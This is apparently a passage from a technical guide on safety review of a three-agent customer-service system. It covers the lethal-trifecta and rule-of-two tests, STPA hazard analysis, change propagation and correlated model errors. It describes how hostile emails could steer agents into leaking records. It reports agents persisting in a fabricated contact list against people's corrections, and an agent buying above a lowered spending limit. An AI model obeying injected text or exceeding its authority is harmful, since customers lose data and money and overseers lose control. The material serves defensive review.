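| The three agents as a group | Untrusted content | Private data | Can communicate externally (Willison) | Can change state or communicate externally (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: they write notes |
| After the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

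Willison's test flags the change because Notify's permission completes the trifecta. Meta's rule flags the group before and after the change, so it doesn't show that the new permission increases the risk.

Willison's test covers only data theft. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can delete their records but can't send anything out. It lacks one part of the trifecta, yet a hostile email could make it delete the records. Meta's rule would flag this agent. An agent that reads strangers' messages and sends email in the company's name would pass both tests as long as it has no private data, but a stranger might still use it to send fake invoices.

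Meta's rule also applies to one session at a time, but shared notes persist between sessions. A hostile instruction that Intake copies into the notes on Monday could reach Notify in a new session on Tuesday. Reviewers who use either test should apply it to every group of agents that share data, and treat a store as untrusted if an outsider's text can get into it. Failing a test applied this way is a good reason to stop a change, but passing isn't enough to approve it.

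### Which operations count as sensitive

The reviewer also has to decide which operations could cause harm. A simple approach is to list sensitive operations in advance, such as running commands or sending email, and search the code for them. AgentFlow's search for prompt-to-tool risks works roughly this way, though it also looks for a path from a prompt to a sensitive operation.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, gives an example of three tools that contain the same operation for running a command on the computer. The first tool puts the agent's input into the command. The second replaces that input with a fixed value, so the agent can't influence what runs. The third accepts the input only if it is on a list of permitted values. A search for the operation would flag all three tools, but an attacker can't exploit the second, and can exploit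 the third only if the list is too permissive.

Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, therefore gathers evidence about each operation from the source code. It records where the inputs come from, whether that source is less trusted, and whether anything checks them on the way. In 67 public agent projects, it found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive. It found a possible route from an input to 41% of them and a possible safeguard for 13%.

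The other 59% aren't necessarily safe. AgentSecGraph mostly follows values through nearby code, and its analysis of JavaScript and TypeScript is weaker than its analysis of Python. A safeguard in the code may also be ineffective. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours. Twenty had safeguards and didn't qualify as vulnerabilities under the test conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting disclosure. These cases are too few to show how common vulnerabilities are, but they support Cui's argument that a sensitive operation isn't necessarily dangerous.

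A reviewer can use this evidence to shorten the list of starting capabilities, but should remove an operation only if outsiders can't influence it or someone has tested the safeguard. An operation's sensitivity also depends on the rest of the system. For example, Records' database query becomes more dangerous when Notify gains permission to message outsiders, even though the query's code stays the same.

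### Cutting a dangerous path

When the closure contains a forbidden outcome, the program can identify the starting capabilities that led to it. The leak in the three-agent system depends on six of the seven. Records' ability to read the notes isn't needed, because rule 5 applies no matter who asked for the records. Removing any one of the six would prevent the leak, so Spera calls the group a minimal unsafe set.

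The definition of a minimal set provides a fast way to check whether a set is minimal. The program computes the closure of the whole set, then computes it again with each member left out in turn, which takes seven closures for six capabilities. This casts doubt on Spera's claim that the check is coNP-complete, which would mean that probably no fast method exists for large systems.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can take much longer. If a forbidden outcome needs 20 steps, and either of two capabilities is enough for each step, there are $2^{20}$ minimal sets, or more than a million. A fix has to remove at least one member of every set, so blocking a step that all the sets share is easier.

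The company doesn't have to give up a capability completely. It can often replace one with a narrower version.

| Capability | Narrower version | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Intake can write to the notes | Intake picks from a fixed list of request types and writes no free text | Details of what the customer asked for |
| Records can write to the notes | Records puts its results in a separate store that only staff can read | Account details in automatic updates |
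| Notify can message outside addresses | Ordinary software fills a fixed template with a case number and a status | More informative messages |

Another idea is to let Notify write only to addresses on customers' accounts. This would stop records from going to strangers, but a dishonest customer could still email Intake with instructions to look up someone else's account. Records might then put that person's details in the notes for the dishonest customer's case, and Notify could send them to the address on the dishonest customer's account. The reviewer should therefore compute the closure again after every proposed fix and include records reaching the wrong customer as a forbidden outcome.

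Some fixes must be enforced while the agents run. Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a system that applies mandatory access control, in which a central policy that agents can't change determines what is allowed. Staff label each agent, tool and database with its security properties. SEAgent then tracks information as it moves between them, checks each path against the policy, and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. For example, a policy could require approval before Notify sends a message that draws on both a customer record and outside text.

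In the researchers' benchmark tests, SEAgent blocked every attack while completing about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer tasks. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so the results don't cover mistakes that agents make on their own. SEAgent also depends on correct labels. If someone mislabels the case notes as internal, the policy could let the leak through.

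For this company, asking for approval would also undo much of the change's benefit. Nearly every case begins with a customer's email, and many need a lookup, so staff would have to approve a large share of Notify's messages. The fixed template suggested at the screening step is probably better, because it cuts the path without making staff read each message.

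## Finding unsafe interactions when every part works

The fixed template keeps private details out of Notify's messages, but Notify can still send a wrong or badly timed status, even if nobody is attacking the company. The closure won't reveal such mistakes, because it lists what the agents can do but not when or in what order they do it.

Timing and circumstance can cause trouble even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, but the ferries' movement caused the parked rental cars to be disabled, and they could not leave the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

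The handbook explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such interactions in advance. Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, helped develop it at MIT. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that would cause them.

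### Losses, hazards and control

A loss is an outcome the organisation wants to prevent, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to one. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, gives the example of a chemical reactor, where deaths from toxic exposure are a loss and the release of a toxic chemical is a hazard. The distinction is useful because engineers can prevent a release, but the number of deaths also depends on who is nearby.

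For the three-agent system, one loss is that a customer loses money or misses a deadline because of something the company told them. Another is that a customer learns about someone else's case. The reviewer writes down three hazards:

- A customer has a false status and nobody is correcting it.
- A customer needs to act but hasn't heard from the company.
- A customer has a status that belongs to another person's case.

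The control structure is a diagram of the controllers, which can be people or programs, the commands they give and the feedback they get. A dependency map, by contrast, shows where data can travel. Each controller has a process model, which is the information it holds about whatever it controls. Accidents often occur when that model is wrong, according to Thomas (2013).

| Controller | Command | Information it acts on | Feedback |
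|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, today | Write to the customer | Notify's message and the case itself | Customers' replies |
| Records | Write a result to the notes, for Notify to use | Customer records up to an hour old | None from Notify |
| Notify, after the change | Send a status to the customer | The notes at the moment it reads them | Replies, by way of Intake |

Records gets no signal when Notify has used a result, and Notify gets none when Records has changed one. This matters less at present because staff can look at the case again before they write to the customer.

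### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could go wrong. The controller may fail to give it when safety requires it, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Suppose a case concerns a refund, and the template's four statuses are "received", "waiting for documents", "approved" and "refused".

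| Form | Records writes a result | Notify sends a status |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Staff refuse a refund, but Records leaves "approved" in the notes | The status changes after Notify has sent it, and Notify sends no correction |
| Wrongly given | Records writes a result under another customer's case number | Notify sends "approved" while staff are still deciding |
| Wrong time or order | Records writes an old result over a newer one | Notify sends a status before Records has finished checking it |
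| Wrong duration | Records stops after the first of a customer's two refunds | Notify keeps sending "waiting for documents" after the documents arrive |

Each entry needs to state the circumstances, because the same command is often safe at other times. For example, the company wants "approved" to be sent once staff have approved the refund. A single message has no duration, so the last form applies only to something like a series of reminders. The third form would also cover the AWS outage, in which one automatic process wrote an old plan over a newer one.

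### A correction that comes too late

In the fourth step, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe command. Suppose a customer emails to ask about her refund. Records' instructions require it to repeat every lookup before closing a request.

1. At 9:02 the query tool stores a copy of the customer's record, which shows the refund as approved.
2. At 9:40 a member of staff finds a mistake and changes the decision to "refused" in the database.
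3. At 10:00 Records looks up the refund. The tool returns the stored copy, which is 58 minutes old and so within its one-hour limit. Records writes "approved" in the notes.
4. At 10:01 Notify reads the notes and sends the customer "approved".
5. At 10:03 Records repeats the lookup. The stored copy has expired, so Records gets the current decision and changes the notes to "refused".

Every part has followed its specification, but the customer has received a false status. The notes are correct from 10:03 onwards, so anyone who inspects them the next day will find nothing wrong. Under the old arrangement, a member of staff would probably have taken more than two minutes to write to the customer and might have seen the correction first, so the delay acted as an unplanned safeguard.

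The analyst looks for causes in Notify's information, feedback and instructions, and in the email service. The note didn't show that Records had yet to repeat the lookup, and nothing alerted Notify to the correction. Its instructions were to send a status as soon as one appeared. Even with all this fixed, the email service could hold a message in a queue until its status was no longer true.

A longer wait wouldn't be enough. If Notify waited an hour, the stored copy would expire, but staff could still change the decision a minute after the message went out. The analysis leads instead to these requirements:

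1. Records marks a result as provisional until it has checked the live database, and Notify can use only confirmed results.
2. Just before a message goes out, ordinary software checks the status against the live database and cancels the message if they differ.
3. If a status changes after the customer has received it, Notify sends a correction within five minutes. If it can't, the software alerts staff.
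4. Each result carries a version number and the customer's account number. The software rejects a result that is older than the one in the notes or belongs to a different account.
5. Before each reminder, the software checks whether the customer has already done what it asks.
6. If a case has more than one refund, Records reports on every one before it closes the request.

The second requirement shortens the time in which a status can go out of date but can't eliminate it, so the company also needs the third. Because the second requirement also gives the sending software access to the customer database, the reviewer has to compute the closure again.

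### Comparison with older methods

Engineers had several methods of hazard analysis before STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "none", "more" or "early" to each flow in a process diagram.

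| Method | Starts from | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of components | Harm when no component has failed, and several failures at once |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Causes the analyst hasn't thought of, and those that depend on timing |
| HAZOP | A diagram of flows and a list of guide words | Harm that needs several deviations together, or none |
| STPA | A control structure | Couplings that the analyst left out of the structure |

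The refund case would be hard to find with FMEA. An engineer could list "sends a false status" as a failure of Notify, but would then look for a fault in Notify and find none. A fault tree could include the case if the analyst already knew about the stored copy and the second lookup. A HAZOP team might find it quickly by asking what happens if a result reaches Notify too early.

Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, separate the methods more sharply. They list STPA as the only method for scenarios that are unsafe even though every part is reliable, and group HAZOP with the methods for failures. This grouping understates what HAZOP can find, because a flow can deviate from its designers' intent without anything failing.

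Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. They refer readers to workshop presentations for the details, and they have a stake in the method.

Finding more scenarios also doesn't prove that a system will have fewer accidents. The refund case is a reason to use STPA for software that directs other software, but not a reason to give up the older methods. For the email service and the database, which can stop working, FMEA is quick and adequate.

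### STPA for agents that use tools

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of AI companies' existing safety measures.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to a colleague, even though no attacker is involved.

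Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, ask what each of them values, and define a possible loss for each value. They then look for behaviour that could cause that loss. In their example, this means the calendar agent must promptly tell all attendees when an event changes, and emails about the change must contain only essential details.

A model might ignore requirements written in ordinary language, so the researchers turn them into rules that separate software could enforce each time the agent uses a tool. The first requirement becomes a rule about information, which bars emails from including anything that should be kept private from their recipients, and the second becomes a rule about order, which requires the agent to email every attendee once after each change to an event. Other rules can allow safe actions without asking the user or require the user to confirm doubtful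 ones.

The rule about order matters because many safeguards can only block an action. SEAgent, for example, can stop Notify from sending a message, but it can't make it send a missing correction. The "not given" row of the STPA table leads directly to rules that require an action.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in a formal model, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a leak in the model without the rules. After the rules were added, it found no violations, and the agent in the model could still reschedule meetings. The researchers haven't yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent, and enforcement will depend on private data being labeled correctly.

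Their example also shows how requirements can conflict. One cautious policy blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent presumably has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the emails needed to meet the second requirement. A reviewer should check requirements both individually and together.

### Six failures to look for

An analyst can overlook scenarios specific to language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six ways groups of agents fail. The reviewer can use these to look for such scenarios in the fourth step of STPA.

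| Failure | What happens | Example in the three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input | Intake misreads case 1058 as 1085, and Notify sends a status to the wrong customer |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret words differently or leave out details | Records writes "approved" about a lookup, and Notify tells the customer that the refund is approved |
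| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models make the same mistake | Intake and Records both read 3/4 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A customer's reply quotes Notify's false "approved", Intake summarises it as confirmation, and Records accepts it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do | Records writes an unchecked result as if a person would read it first |
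| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | The company rewards Notify for speed and Records for accuracy, so Notify sends results before Records has checked them |

The categories overlap. The late correction could go under communication, theory of mind or mixed motives, but finding the case matters more than classifying it.

Some of these failures grow as they pass from agent to agent. The Gradient Institute's 2026 report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. Other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

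Its main remedy for misunderstandings is to replace free text between agents with a form that has fixed fields. If the case notes had separate fields for the lookup approval and the refund decision, Notify would be less likely to confuse them. Software could also refuse an incomplete form, whereas an agent may guess what is missing from an incomplete note. A form won't help if Records puts a wrong value in the right field, so the company would still need the checks against the live database.

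### Building evidence in stages

A scenario on paper doesn't show how often agents will behave that way. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes the organisation to a little more possible harm:

1. simple simulations that probe how the agents interact;
2. tests of the system in an isolated but realistic copy of its environment;
3. a small pilot with real work, extra safeguards and closer human supervision;
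4. full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before. If the pilot's results differ from the simulation's, the organisation should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues also want any agent to be retested after a software update.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate $p$ by a safety factor $n$ to allow for differences between simulation and real use. If Notify sends a false status in 1% of simulated cases and the factor is 3, the company should plan for 3%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and multiplying doesn't help with a failure that never appeared in the simulation, because its simulated rate is zero. They recommend provoking rare failures deliberately. In the refund case, testers could change the decision in the database while the query tool still holds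 the old copy.

They also warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems. In the refund case, if staff approve each of Notify's messages during the pilot, most messages will wait several minutes, and Records' corrections will usually arrive in time. The pilot could go perfectly, and the false statuses would begin when staff stopped approving messages. At least part of the pilot should therefore run at full speed, perhaps with messages sent to test accounts.

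### Agents that belong to someone else

The company controls its own three agents, but a customer may have an AI assistant that reads Notify's messages and acts on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns organisations against treating such a system as purely internal. If the customer's assistant reads "approved" at 10:01 and immediately spends the refund, the correction at 10:03 comes too late.

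The 2026 report identifies several difficulties when agents belong to different organisations. The first is that two agents can use the same form but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". The organisations can agree on definitions, and their agents can confirm the terms with each other before committing to a transaction.

The organisations also can't inspect each other's agents or read each other's logs. In STPA's terms, each has only part of the control structure. Neither can test the whole system alone, so the report recommends joint tests in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, an organisation can build plausible stand-ins for the other side's agents, but the results depend on how well it guesses their behaviour.

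Commitments are also harder to undo. The report gives the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through a dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer time to withdraw.

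These remedies require some agreement between the organisations. The company has no such agreement with most customers' assistants. For unknown agents, the report advises assuming that any of them may be hostile and limiting what one's own agents can do. The template already does much of this. The company could also state in each message when the status was correct and whether it is final, so that a well-designed assistant could determine when to wait.

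### Analysts, time and probabilities

One objection to STPA is that its results depend on the analyst. Someone who didn't know about Records' second lookup could easily miss the late correction. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make gaps visible. Such a structure can reveal an empty cell in a table but not a controller missing from the control structure diagram, so the owners of all three agents and the staff who now write to customers should check that diagram.

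The work also takes time. If 20 agents each give five commands, reviewers must consider four forms of each of the 100 commands, which makes 400 questions before anyone looks for causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. A company can reduce the work by keeping the tables and revising only the entries for commands whose controller, information or feedback has changed. For the change to Notify, that could mean revising the eight entries in the table above.

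Language models could do some of the repetitive work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. But a model that helps with a safety analysis can make dangerous mistakes, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and derives 29 principles for it, 21 about the analysis it writes and eight about the software and people around it. If the company uses the same model to run Notify and to analyse it, the analysis may miss the same problems as the agent. A person should at least draw the control structure and decide which losses matter.

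The last objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, so a manager can't tell which scenario to fix first. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random the way worn parts do, which makes probabilities unreliable. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

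Figures can still be useful even though the one for the battery was misleading, and an STPA scenario often shows what to count. The company's logs already record when Notify reads a result and when Records corrects one, so the company can count how often a correction comes after Notify has used the result. Suppose this happens for one result in 200. At 300 messages a day, the new system would send about three false statuses every two days. The company could then weigh those errors against the extra work of checking the live database before each message.

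## Estimating how far a change spreads and what fails together

Counting late corrections gives the company the rate of one failure in one place. The company also needs to know how likely a change in one agent is to alter the others, and how likely two safeguards are to fail on the same case. The reviewer estimates the spread of a change by following the edges on the map that carry data and instructions, and estimates joint failures from the separate list of things the agents share, such as the model provider and its hourly quota.

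### How a change travels between parts

When helicopter makers alter one part for a customer, other parts often need redesigning to fit, which is costly. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001) describes a case study of this problem at GKN Westland Helicopters and a prototype computer tool for predicting how such changes spread. Clarkson, Simons and Eckert published their full change prediction method in 2004.

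The method uses a design structure matrix, a square grid with the same list of parts along the top and down the side. An entry means a change to the column's part can spread to the row's part. Cambridge Advanced Modeller, a program that includes the method, stores in each cell the likelihood that the change spreads and its impact, meaning how much of the row's part engineers would have to redesign. Multiplying the two gives a risk.

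In a helicopter, a change has spread once engineers must redesign a second part. An agent can start to behave differently without anyone editing it, so for agents it makes more sense to count any change in behaviour that the owner would want to know about. Suppose the owners of the three agents estimate these likelihoods for a typical edit to a prompt:

| Agent affected | Edit to Intake | Edit to Records | Edit to Notify |
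|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | – | 0 | 0.1 |
| Records | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| Notify | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

An edit to Intake can affect Notify directly, because Notify reads Intake's summaries in the case notes. It can also affect Notify through Records, which may look up different things and write different results. The likelihood of that longer route is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Notify stays the same only if neither route carries the change, so the combined likelihood is

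$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.5 \times 0.4) = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

The matrix entry alone would have suggested 30%.

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.8 is correct only if the two routes are independent. That is doubtful here because both start from the same summaries, so an edit large enough to change what Records does will probably change what Notify does too. Without assuming independence, the answer could be anywhere from 0.3, if the longer route carries a change only when the direct one does, to 0.5, if the two never carry the same change.

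Treating routes that share a link as independent overstates how likely a change is to spread. Suppose a change to Intake has a 0.5 likelihood of reaching Records, which could then affect Notify in two separate ways, each with a likelihood of 0.4. Each route from Intake to Notify has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so treating the two as independent gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But both depend on the change reaching Records first, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32.

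### What the helicopter model can and can't predict

The best-known example of the method is a model of Westland's EH101 helicopter. Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006) report in *Heuristics for Change Prediction* that it has 19 parts and 30% of the possible links between them, which is roughly 100 links. In models like this, the likelihoods come from interviews and meetings with experienced designers. Keller and colleagues question how reliable these estimates are, because people are poor at judging likelihoods and an exact calculation can't correct a bad guess.

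The number of routes also grows very quickly. For a diesel engine with 41 parts and 254 links, Keller and colleagues estimated about 8 × 10¹⁹ routes, almost two million of which had six steps or fewer. They therefore tried three simple measures that need only the map: the number of steps between two parts, the number of links someone would have to cut to separate them, and the number of neighbours they share. Together these explained 58% of the variation in the diesel engine's calculated likelihoods. For the helicopter, none of them explained more than 11% by itself, because a few of its links were far more likely to carry a change than the rest.

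Keller and colleagues compared the measures with the method's own results, so the figures don't show how well the measures or the method would predict the effects of real changes. Still, a reviewer who has a map but no likelihoods could reasonably start with pairs of agents that are close together and joined by several routes.

A company with agents can also measure how often a change spreads, which helicopter designers had to guess. It can run 200 saved emails through the old and new versions of Intake and count how often Notify's message differs. The result applies only to the edit under review.

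The change prediction method counts each part as changing only once. In *Can Change Prediction Help Prioritise Redesign Work in Future Engineering Systems?*, Wynn, Caldwell and Clarkson (2010) point out that real changes often come back to the part where they began. When they simulated changes to the EH101 helicopter with such loops included, some parts passed on more than one change on average. A simulated change could therefore keep growing, so they had to cut each chain off after ten steps.

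The loop between Notify and the customers can grow in the same way. Suppose 20% of messages get a reply and Notify answers 90% of replies. Each message then leads to an average of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 more, and the average exchange has

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.18} \approx 1.2$$

messages from Notify. If a customer's mail program replies to everything, the 0.18 becomes 0.9 and the average rises to ten. If Notify also answers every reply, the exchange never ends. A cap on messages per case would prevent this, whatever the true percentages are.

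Wynn and colleagues summarise interviews at Westland, which found that a part can absorb a change, pass it on or multiply it. The fixed template absorbs changes because new wording in the notes can't reach the customer. Spare capacity can also absorb them. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, which draws on cases from an aerospace and an automotive company, reports that changes tend to spread when coupled parts have too little margin between them.

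Margins are often easier to measure than likelihoods. Suppose the provider allows 1,000 model requests an hour, the agents use 700 in the busiest hour, and customers' replies to Notify would add 200. The margin would shrink from 300 requests to 100. The change to Notify would stay within the limit, but the next change might stop all three agents, so the reviewer should record the new margin on the map.

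### A score with chosen penalties

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a simpler estimate in their framework for banks. Each agent has a risk score $R$, based on its possible impact, its autonomy and its tools. If other agents that it depends on, directly or indirectly, fail a validation test, its score rises to

$$R^C = R + 15F + 5B$$

where $F$ is the number of failed agents upstream and $B$ is the number that the system has blocked because of those failures. In their simulation of 17 agents, one that formats reports starts with a score of 4.8. When an agent that executes trades fails, the formatter has one failed and two blocked agents upstream, and its score rises to 4.8 + 15 + 10 = 29.8.

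Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the 15 and the 5 themselves, so the score isn't a probability, and doubling it doesn't mean twice the danger. An agent that reads a failed agent's output once a month gets the same 15 points as one that uses it for every decision. They sensibly use the score only to report severity. An agent is blocked if any path leads to it from a failed agent, whatever its score.

In the simulation, the failure blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees that result, so the simulation shows only that the program follows the rule, not that a real fault would stop at the same place.

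The graph cannot contain loops, so Narayanan and Nagaraj make a new copy of each agent in a loop for every round, up to a fixed maximum. With a maximum of four rounds, the three-agent system would become 12 nodes. The company would have to enforce the same maximum on the running agents, or the graph would describe a different system. The change to Notify also makes blocking more drastic, because once customers' replies connect Notify back to Intake, a failure in any of the three agents can reach the other two.

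The graph misses failures that don't travel along a path. The four most critical agents in the simulation have nothing upstream and no edges between them, so when one fails, the other three stay approved. If all four used the same model, they could share the weakness that made one fail.

### The chance that two agents are wrong together

Some statuses depend on what a customer wrote, so software can't confirm them with a database lookup. Suppose the company adds a second agent, Checker, which reads these cases and chooses a status without seeing Notify's choice. Software sends the message only if the two agents agree. In tests on difficult cases, each agent is wrong 10% of the time.

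If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of difficult cases, and Checker looks like an excellent safeguard.

If the reviewer knows nothing about how the errors are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It can't exceed 10%, because both agents can't be wrong more often than either one is. It could be zero, because 10% and 10% leave enough room for the errors to fall on entirely different cases. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For two agents with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they are

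$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\leq\; P(\text{both wrong}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The lower limit is above zero only when the agents are wrong very often. For example, if each were wrong 60% of the time, both would be wrong in at least 20% of cases.

Nuclear engineers needed a figure between these extremes because plants have duplicate pumps and generators that sometimes fail together. In the 1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicates. Analysts estimate it from plant records. If the records for pairs of identical pumps show 80 failures of one pump alone and 10 events in which both failed, then 20 of the 100 pump failures happened in shared events, and the beta factor is 0.2.

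With a beta factor of 0.2, Notify's 10% error rate splits into 2% from causes it shares with Checker and 8% from causes of its own. Checker's splits in the same way. Both agents are wrong if a shared cause occurs or if their separate errors happen to coincide:

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + (0.8 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264$$

The result is about 2.6%, mostly from the shared causes. A third agent of the same kind would therefore add little. If the shared causes affected all three, the figure would fall only to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%, whereas if failures were independent it would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

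The table shows the results for 1,000 difficult cases, along with the number in which at least one agent is wrong.

| Assumption | Both agents wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 190 |
| Beta factor of 0.2 | 26 | 174 |
| No assumption | 0 to 100 | 100 to 200 |

When agents make errors on the same cases, a checker catches fewer of them, but a chain in which every agent has to be right fails less often, because the errors fall on fewer cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for pairs of agents whose failures tend to coincide. Assuming that failures are independent is therefore cautious for a chain such as Records and Notify, but unsafe for a safeguard such as Checker.

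### How aircraft engineers look for shared causes

A beta factor gives the size of the problem but doesn't identify its causes. Aircraft engineers have to find the causes, and the crash of United Airlines Flight 232 shows why.

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, so the pilots would keep some control if one or two failed. The burst disabled the system that the tail engine powered, and fragments cut the lines of the other two where they ran through the tail. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

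If each of the three hydraulic systems failed on one flight in 10,000 and the failures were independent, all three would fail on one flight in a trillion. That calculation omits the engine as a shared cause of failure. The systems were separate on a diagram of the hydraulics, but their lines ran close enough together for one engine burst to damage all three.

ARP4761A, a guideline on aircraft safety assessment from the standards body SAE International, describes three ways to look for such causes, each of which can be turned into a question about agents.

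| Analysis | What aircraft engineers examine | Question about agents | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Equipment in the same part of the aircraft | What is stored or runs in the same place, and can one fault there affect several agents? | Notify and Checker read the same case notes, so one bad summary misleads both |
| Particular risks analysis | The effects of one outside event, such as a bird strike, a fire or an engine burst, on every system | What would a provider outage, a stolen password or a flood of hostile emails disable at once? | An outage stops Checker along with the agents it checks |
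| Common mode analysis | Claims that two failures are independent | What do two safeguards share in their design, data, suppliers or staff? | Notify and Checker use the same model, and one person wrote both prompts |

Common mode analysis also exposes a weakness in the safeguards from the refund case. Records confirms each result against the live customer database, and the sending software then checks the status against the same database. These checks protect against old copies of the data but not against errors in the database itself. If a staff member enters a refund decision on the wrong account, both checks will confirm it.

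Removing a shared cause of failure can create another problem. If Checker read customers' original emails instead of Intake's summaries, a bad summary would no longer mislead both agents. But hostile text in an email would then reach Checker directly, and the reviewer would have to compute the closure again.

When a shared cause has to remain, it helps to limit the damage it can do. After the United crash, the manufacturer added a valve that closes off part of one hydraulic system if fluid leaks from the tail, so the pilots keep some control. The company could similarly give staff a switch that stops all outgoing messages and works without the model provider or the shared database account.

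### Evidence that language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how many of the questions that both got wrong had the same wrong answer from both.

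On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more choices, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

This matters for Checker because the software sends a message only when both agents choose the same status. There are four possible statuses, so three are wrong in any given case, as on Helm. If the agents' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong statuses, both would choose the same wrong status in a third of 1% of difficult cases, or about 3 in 1,000. With a beta factor of 0.2, both would be wrong in 2.6% of difficult cases. If they then agreed 60% of the time, as on Helm, they would choose the same wrong status in about 16 difficult cases in 1,000.

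Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Replacing Checker's model with a better one could therefore reduce its errors while making the remaining ones more like Notify's.

Some of this agreement may have innocent explanations. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and count as sharing an error. A question may also have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others. The study compares two models' answers only when both are wrong, so it can't show how often that happens.

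Bhardwaj and colleagues measured that directly, with agents doing retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and scored every result with ordinary code. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. The first always used Mistral Small, while the second used Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from Google. They ran 6,000 tasks with each combination.

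| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
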